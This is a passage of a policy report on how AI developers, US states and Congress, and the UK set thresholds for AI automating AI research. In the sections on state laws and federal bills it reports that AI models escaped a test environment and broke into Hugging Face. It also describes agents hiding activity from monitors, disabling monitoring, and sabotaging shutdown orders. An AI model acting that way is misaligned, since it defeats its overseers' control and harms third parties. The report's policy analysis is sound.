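The second report, in August, rated the risk "low". It found that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company was less sure of its conclusion than before, partly because, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, its models scored so well on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

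METR again disagreed in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models in use on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by that date. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The threshold is 2, and the measurement is too uncertain for this figure alone to show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not, though.

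On 2 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a document for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document that accompanies a new model) that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain, and that it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. On 10 November, Anthropic told the Commission that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

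As Zinner notes, the last two statements are compatible. The system card assesses one model, while the filing covers the whole company's direction. The words "or expect" in the policy allow Anthropic to act on a forecast. This is reasonable because benchmark scores jump only after the research behind the jump is finished, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. However, a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

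Some observers thought the threshold had already been met without any forecast. Cotra (2026) based this view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on METR's separate assessment of the company and the wording of the policy. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted evidence.

It is also unclear how much the determination requires of Anthropic. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has said that the company meets the threshold but its newest released model does not, so on a literal reading it may have no highly capable model to review. METR reviewed the August report anyway, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report on how the company is doing relative to its policy, according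 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's most concrete measures since then go beyond those listed in the policy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with the months it takes to develop a model, but it gives the company time to test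 a new model before using it to improve the next one.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put AI research under the broader heading "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to escape and survive on its own. At the Critical level, a model could conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI's example was a model that found and validated a way to halve the computation needed for a given result.

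OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced version 2 of the framework, which made "AI Self-improvement" a category of its own. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

The Critical level has two alternative tests:

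- The model is a research scientist of superhuman ability. OpenAI calls this a leading indicator, because it could appear before progress speeds up.
- AI produces a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator.

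The High level measures how much help researchers get, which can differ greatly from the research output that the second Critical test measures. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may need to work about ten times as fast for AI capabilities to keep improving at twice the normal rate, because computing power is also limited and the easiest discoveries come first. Her figure is very uncertain, but she is right that researchers must speed up by more than overall progress does, which implies that a company could go well past OpenAI's High level before its overall progress doubled.

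OpenAI's Critical level also comes much later than Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic responds to an expected doubling of speed, whereas OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold acceleration that has already lasted for months. A company using only that indicator could go from two to four times the normal speed without crossing another threshold. OpenAI's leading indicator is meant to prevent this, but the framework gives no test for "superhuman", so much depends on the judgement of the staff who assess the model.

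At the High level, the framework requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft, but not to add the safeguards for users that it requires for dangerous biological knowledge. This makes sense because a model that helps OpenAI's own researchers could be risky without any outside user. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework did not say what these would be, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted at the time.

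OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results of tests on research and engineering tasks before company leaders decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the model did not reach High for self-improvement, although it treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The framework concerns a model's effect on researchers' work, so many copies of OpenAI's automated "research intern" running without breaks might have an effect comparable to a mid-career engineer's, even though an intern sounds less capable.

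In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is a separate category from self-improvement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this assessment and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. The company does not appear to have published new thresholds for self-improvement, so the April 2025 wording seems to remain in force.

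### Google DeepMind's two research thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The first version, in May 2024, had one level for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. A second level covered a model that could fully automate that research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

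The February 2025 version changed the example of acceleration from three times the pace of algorithmic progress to twice the 2020–2024 rate of overall AI progress. Version 3.0, from September 2025, removed both the number and the years. A model now reaches the "acceleration" level if people have used it to accelerate AI development and if progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the "automation" level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

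The acceleration level therefore depends on what has already happened, while the automation level depends on what a model could do. In the automation level, "any team" could mean a single team or every team. Only the first reading makes that level somewhat easier to reach than Anthropic's replacement test. The acceleration level sets no number or baseline period, so Google has more discretion than Anthropic or OpenAI.

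Google checks for both levels with "early warning" tests, which have a lower alert threshold to give the company time to prepare. In February 2026, it reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in one of a set of research engineering tasks, cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. The model's average score across the tasks stayed below the alert threshold, so Google concluded that the model had not reached either level. The choice of an average matters because a research programme could benefit a great deal from a model that was superhuman at a few tasks and mediocre at the rest.

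A model that reaches a research level needs stronger protection against theft, and the standard is higher for automation than for acceleration. Since version 3.0, Google has also reviewed safety cases before large-scale internal use of such models.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that raised billions from investors and used its models only for its own research might have little revenue, so it could be exempt from these duties while posing the risk that developers' thresholds for automated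 AI research are meant to address.

A large developer must publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it uses, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

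California's SB 53 doesn't specify where a threshold should be or what must happen when a model reaches it, so a developer with a cautious framework takes on stricter duties than one with a permissive framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a modest sum for these companies. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

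California also collects some information that the public doesn't see. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have applied to developers regardless of what they wrote in their own frameworks. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an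 office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but adds independent audits. Under the other two laws, the state may not learn of a violation unless an employee reports it. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the logs it described and reported the results honestly, but an audit against the company's own framework would not show whether its thresholds were sensible.

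### Whether the laws cover automated research

None of the three laws appears to set a threshold for automated AI research. They cover it indirectly, through the risks a framework must address.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of several things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's definition is similar. The definition includes loss of control but not rapid progress, so a company could double the speed of its research with AI and have nothing to report, unless it linked the acceleration to one of these outcomes in its assessment.

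Suppose a large developer lets AI agents choose and run most of its experiments. If it considers this an extensive internal use, its framework must explain how it reviews the risks before going ahead, and its summaries to California should cover any risk assessment it has made. The state might learn that the company judged the risk to be low without learning that agents now choose the experiments, because the law doesn't require the summaries to describe how the company divides its work.

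If an agent hides its activity from monitoring software, SB 53 treats this as a critical safety incident when the agent deceives the developer to subvert the developer's controls and does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. If an agent escapes the developer's control without such deception, the event counts as loss of control only if it causes death or injury. An agent that broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might therefore fall outside both categories, depending on whether it deceived its developer in this way.

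The laws can also fail to cover a developer's research threshold because of the document it appears in. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The framework it published for California covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control. The state can enforce that framework, but it probably could not enforce the acceleration threshold in the voluntary policy. Anthropic's statement that it had met the threshold appeared in a prospectus, and securities law lets investors sue over misleading claims in such documents. That liability may have given the company a stronger reason to be accurate than any state AI law did.

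### Who should write the standard

Critics object that these laws let companies write the standards the state holds them to. A company can set a threshold far above its current models, interpret it leniently when a model comes close, and revise it afterwards. Anthropic changed the wording of its research threshold three times between February and July 2026. It explained each revision, and some of the changes made the test clearer, but a company under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to avoid costly safeguards.

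Competition adds to this pressure. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic is reluctant to act alone for similar reasons. If every developer's safeguards depend on what the others do, regulators can learn less from a published framework about how a company will behave under competition.

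Ambiguous wording can make even a clear duty to comply hard to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The commentary on the framework's 2025 version had already qualified its reading of that provision with "probably". An official enforcing the law would have to interpret OpenAI's own document, which the company could revise.

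Defenders of the approach reply that legislators could not have written a better threshold. A law passed in 2024 might well have copied Anthropic's test of an entry-level researcher's job, and less than 18 months later the company found that test too subjective to apply. A law that listed benchmark scores would have become outdated even sooner, since models have saturated the tests. Anthropic says that even its current threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has far more data on its own research than any legislature does. Publishing and enforcing the companies' thresholds at least lets officials compare them before choosing a common rule.

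This is a good argument against fixing a precise number in a statute, but it doesn't justify letting the company also assess whether it has reached the threshold. A law can require review by outsiders with access to the evidence, whoever writes the definition. METR's reviews show why that access matters. In the private version of the August report, METR saw figures that put the company much closer to its threshold than the public version suggested. Anthropic's own policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a safety case and whether that case is adequate.

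From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It could propose that the law cover developers with little revenue. But this process covers only the definitions, and legislators would have to regulate the contents of companies' frameworks to set a common threshold for automated research.

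## Federal proposals in the United States to monitor or ban self-improving AI

California, New York and Illinois let developers write their own thresholds. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would instead address automated AI research in federal law, but none has passed. The mildest would add questions to existing voluntary safety tests, and the harshest would impose prison sentences.

The table compares the wording of four proposals. The first two quotations come from the bills themselves, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The third is from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). No text of the fourth appears to be public, so its wording follows *'Civilizational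 extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which describes a summary that the sponsor gave to CNBC.

| Proposal | Words that cover AI research | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) | "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of an artificial intelligence system" | Disclosure and a test, if the developer volunteers for federal evaluation |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | "automated AI development capabilities" | A topic in a plan for Congress |
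| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development" | A ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying the system |
| Human Control Over AI Act (no public text) | Models that recursively self-improve | A ban until safeguards exist and an agency approves |

### The 2024 testing instruction

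The federal government asked for tests of this ability before any of these bills existed. In his October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, President Biden told the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

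That last item covered a model that could build a better hacking model, but not obviously one that could make ordinary training twice as efficient, even if this led to a much more powerful system. The memorandum also didn't set any level of ability that would require action, and the tests depended on companies' cooperation.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept the voluntary approach. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

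### A condition on voluntary tests

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August 2026. Under the bill, NIST's director could agree to test a developer's frontier model before deployment only if two conditions were met.

If the director asked, the developer would have to disclose how much it had used AI to do or assist the research and development behind that model. The disclosure could include any figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much AI was used "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. The evaluation would also have to test whether the new model can do or assist AI research autonomously. Separately, the director would have to assess trends in this ability across AI systems.

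The bill thus combines a disclosure of how much the developer delegated to AI systems in building the model with a test of how capable the model is of helping to build its successor. Because the disclosure covers any AI system the developer used, it could reveal an internal research model that the company had never released.

The sponsors' description of the bill differs from its text in two ways. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from Rep. George Whitesides' office, says the bill directs CAISI to monitor these trends, but the text assigns the job to NIST's director and never mentions CAISI. This makes little practical difference, since the director can delegate the work. The release also says federal evaluators would gain the authority to request companies' internal figures, but in the text that authority comes from an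 agreement the developer can decline to sign. Harrigan's statement, on Capitol Releases, is clearer about this, saying the bill puts no new mandates on American companies.

The word "self-improving" appears only in the title. The text doesn't define "autonomously", and it lets the director decide which systems count as "frontier". "Facilitate" is broad and could cover a program that cleans training data overnight. The AI system being developed doesn't have to be a successor to the one developing it, so a model that built a spam filter unaided would also show the capability. These false positives would do little harm because they would lead only to a question or a test.

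The phrase "without human review" is more likely to miss AI work that people barely check. An engineer who approves several hundred changes a day has arguably reviewed them all, so the company could report that AI did almost nothing unreviewed. The request for the company's method partly solves this, because evaluators could see whether the company counted a single click as review. They could also ask for logs, since the bill's list of information to request only gives examples. But they would have no right to inspect the company's systems to check what it gave them.

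The larger gap is that the disclosure depends on a pre-deployment evaluation. A company that never intended to deploy a model would have no reason to sign an agreement about evaluating it. Others could avoid the disclosure by refusing federal testing, and the government would then also lose the chance to test their models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. The bill's sponsors seem to be relying on developers to value these tests enough to accept the new conditions. They have some reason to, since more than 1,300 AI company employees asked for government help in managing automated AI development in a July statement, Pacing the Frontier, and the sponsors present the bill as a response to it.

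### The Hugging Face break-in as a motive

Several sponsors also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Whitesides's office pointed out that no federal agency had advance visibility into the incident. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont used it to argue for a ban. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the models had also accessed four other publicly available services, and that Sanders's office cited similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills.

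The break-in is good evidence that developers can lose control of models before releasing them. It is weaker evidence for a rule about automated research, because the agents were attacking computers rather than designing a new model. The monitoring bill's disclosures would not have provided a warning, since they cover how a company built a model and not what its agents do during a test.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain events, including the system sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding its actions from monitors, changing its own safety restrictions without authorisation, or gaining unauthorised access to its own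 weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The department could also act if unintended behaviour by an AI system killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in economic damage.

None of these triggers requires a definition of self-improvement. An investigator can use records to establish whether a system disabled its monitoring, which is much easier than deciding whether it has "greatly accelerated" research. But an order can come only after such an event, and a company could hand all its research to obedient AI systems without triggering an order.

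The bill also covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and only companies that offer such a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It apparently would not have covered the internal OpenAI model that had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, tried to write self-improvement into federal law a month before the break-in. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have extended a definition to AI that "may possess" signs of "ambition". It listed hacking, deception and "recursively self-improving AI" among those signs, but did not define the last term. Treating self-improvement as a sign of ambition is a mistake, because a company can deliberately run the whole self-improvement loop with models that have no aims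 of their own. "May possess" also sets a very low standard of proof.

### Compulsory evaluation by the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to take part in tests run by the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

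The bill mentions automated AI development only once. It requires the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan within 360 days and update it every year. The plan must recommend permanent rules and summarise what the tests reveal about a list of subjects that includes "automated AI development capabilities". Even the highest possible score on this ability would have no legal consequence. The sponsors reason that Congress needs test data before it can decide where to set a threshold, which seems sensible given how quickly Anthropic outgrew its first one.

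The bill handles internal models better than its brief mention of research suggests. It defines "deploy" as giving outsiders access, so the ban on deployment doesn't restrict internal use. But anyone who designs an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce must take part in the programme, and this duty begins when they take steps to start a training run. The government could therefore examine a research model before the company released it. The company might argue that a model it never sells is not "for use in" commerce, but it would be using the model to design products for sale.

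The compute threshold could also exclude some of the systems the bill aims to study. A research agent might run many copies of a smaller model for months, but only the compute used to train the model counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The bill separately includes self-modification in its definition of artificial superintelligence. An AI system qualifies if it can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that could circumvent human control, or if it could easily be modified to meet all three conditions. This would exclude ordinary software that a definition based on self-modification alone might cover. The programme would advise Congress on options for preventing or managing such a system, including nationalisation.

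### A ban based on what a model could do

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published a fuller proposal on 23 September. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it.

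The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their description of superintelligence over time. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes it as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could arguably have included chatbots already on sale. Their later release, reposted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as a system that exceeds human performance across "most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Neither description mentions self-improvement.

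Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains this as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The bill would cover such models, but its wording is much broader. Reason points out that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the text, with no definition. The bill instead lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would make a system illegal if it had any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development.

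This wording sets a capability threshold. It doesn't require that a system work without people or that one model improve the next. A hospital that used a model only to summarise patient notes could therefore be in breach if the same model could also run AI experiments. The bill covers internal as well as external deployment, which closes the gap in the EU's rules. But because it also bans possession, it could apply to a university that had downloaded a capable model and never used it for AI research.

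How much the bill bans depends heavily on the meaning of "automate". Programs that tune a network's settings have automated a small part of AI research for years. Reason reads the clause broadly and concludes that it would outlaw the leading developers' current models. A defendant could answer that automating "the process" means automating all or most of it, and American courts sometimes resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Even on that reading, the prosecution could argue that the model "greatly" accelerates research. The quoted clause gives no rate or baseline for "greatly", and Anthropic needed several revisions to settle on its own rate and baseline.

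The sponsors' 23 September release supports the broad reading where it says, in the present tense, that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". But in the same release, Casar describes the capability he wants to halt as AI developing new AI "instead of humans", which is much closer to the strict meaning. A court would start from the statute's own words, and the quoted clause doesn't include "instead of humans".

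Another precursor is self-modification, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as an AI system's capacity to modify its own functions. If the clause is as broad as this description, it could cover the hospital monitor that retrains itself under an FDA-approved plan. Hawley and Blumenthal treat a similar trait as one of three conditions that must all apply, whereas here it would be enough by itself.

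These ambiguities are more serious because the penalties, according to Reason, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, and developers often can't tell exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Starting a large training run could therefore expose the people responsible to prosecution if they knew the model might turn out to be good at AI research.

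There is still a reasonable case for a broad ban. A rule that applied only once a system improved itself without people might take effect too late to stop it. A rule based on capability applies earlier and still covers a developer that keeps one engineer in the process. Casar also argues that no other industry is allowed to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the aim, one of whom considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development.

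Critics object to the bill's potential effects as well as its wording. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he also hopes for medical breakthroughs. That answers part of Castro's objection, but the models most useful to medical researchers may well be those that can also do AI research. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

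### Khanna's proposed ban on self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September. He does not appear to have introduced it since, so its exact definition is unknown. News reports based on his summary differ in ways that would matter in a statute.

According to Stan, the ban would cover models that recursively improve themselves *or* that alter, without human involvement, their main goals or the controls used to contain them and shut them down. Common Dreams describes a ban on AI capable of improving itself *and* modifying its objectives without human input. A model that steadily improved itself while keeping its original goals would be illegal under Stan's version but legal under the Common Dreams version. The reports also differ over whether a model must do these things or only be capable of them. If the capability is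 enough, a developer could break the law without ever letting the model use it.

In a television interview, Khanna defined the target as AI that people no longer train and that "can train itself", IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports. Taken literally, this would include AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017 and which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It might exclude a team of AI models that designed and trained a separate, stronger model, because no model in that process trains itself. Developers are building something closer to this second case.

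In the same interview, Khanna supported the Sanders–Casar bill and said that it specifically targeted self-improving AI, which he said was not yet possible. The bill's sponsors say that today's models can already automate research. Khanna's claim is correct under the strict definition of self-improvement, and the sponsors' claim is plausible under the loose one, but a company trying to comply would need to know which definition the law uses.

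The rest of Khanna's proposal could make a vague definition easier to work with. The ban would last only until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, so it would work more like a licence requirement than a permanent ban. The agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, so its authority would cover unreleased research models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. They could see which experiments AI had chosen and how carefully people had checked them, evidence that the state laws don't provide.

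Khanna would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, logging or kill switches, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These offences depend on what a person did and are much clearer than a ban on "self-improving" models. Khanna says he based the bill on conversations with AI safety groups, including METR, not on what AI executives asked for.

### The administration and the White House accord

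Trump opposes binding rules of this kind. In September, he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and said he had directed his administration to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. That could cause confusion if Congress banned superintelligence, because officials would be using almost the same term for AI in general.

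On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Its reported terms do not appear to define self-improvement or set a threshold for automated research. An auditor might examine how a company uses AI in its research, but without such a threshold would have no common standard to apply.

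The same day, Trump told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other". House Speaker Mike Johnson also said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, and he had earlier argued that Congress was less qualified than the developers to understand the technology. Lack of expertise is a fair reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a poor reason to reject the monitoring bill or the Hawley–Blumenthal programme, which are meant to give the government the information it lacks.

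Some Republicans want the government to look more closely at self-improving AI without regulating it. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked the administration to offer voluntary federal tests of these systems but proposed no numerical threshold, according to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems* (2026). A broader bipartisan draft in the House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reports. As under the Illinois law, the auditors would check compliance but not whether a company's thresholds were sensible.

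### After the November elections

Landes reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections and that both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were still in committee. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* listed the monitoring bill as "introduced", and the Senate had referred the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee in 2025. Neither bill appears to have advanced since. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

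The new majority will control which bills get hearings and votes, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Supporters of any ban will therefore need many Republican votes, unless Trump changes his mind.

Casar seems to have adjusted his plans accordingly. In early November, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on that alone would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill. If he copies its clause on research, the skinny bill could still outlaw most leading models. Using his phrase "instead of humans" would spare coding assistants, but he would have to specify which research decisions people must make and how much they must understand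 before approving an AI system's work.

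## Thresholds proposed by the UK AI Security Institute and by independent researchers

Casar would have to specify which research decisions people must continue to make, a problem that the British government and some independent researchers are also working on. Few of their proposals are written in legal language, and many don't say who would take the measurements. But several explain what human control would involve in more detail than the American bills do.

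### Britain's letter, primer and promised standards

De Zoete and Burnikell, the two directors of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warns that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The directors believed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also said there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

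Some of AISI's evidence comes from cybersecurity. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at under five months, and it says the strongest models released since then are improving even faster. These figures show that capabilities are growing quickly, but not how much of the growth comes from AI doing research. The letter also cites data from the companies, which bear more directly on that question.

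In the technical primer it published on the same day as the letter, AISI reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which "no human intervention is needed". The word "needed" makes this definition harder to evade than one based on whether a person took part. A company that kept an engineer to press "approve" would still meet it if the research would have gone equally well without her. That would be hard to prove. An inspector might have to compare projects with and without her approval, or look for occasions when she rejected something and turned out to be right.

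Burnham defined recursive self-improvement differently when he spoke to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes him describing it as AI systems building themselves "without human control". The line he proposed is that people must always retain control over AI systems.

A threshold based on human intervention can give a different result from one based on human control. Suppose one company lets agents choose, run and judge experiments for a month without help, while engineers read the logs and can stop the work at any time. This would be full automation in AISI's sense, but the engineers arguably remain in control. At a second company, the agents often need an engineer's help, so the work is not fully automated. But the engineers no longer understand most of the changes the agents make, and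 haven't noticed that one of them disabled part of the monitoring software. The second company is probably more dangerous, and only Burnham's wording would cover it. But his wording is much harder to test, because a regulator would have to judge how well people understand the system and whether they could stop it in practice.

Burnham wants other countries to agree on four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. The first three could each become a legal duty, but none of the four sets a threshold, such as a limit on how much research a developer may hand to AI.

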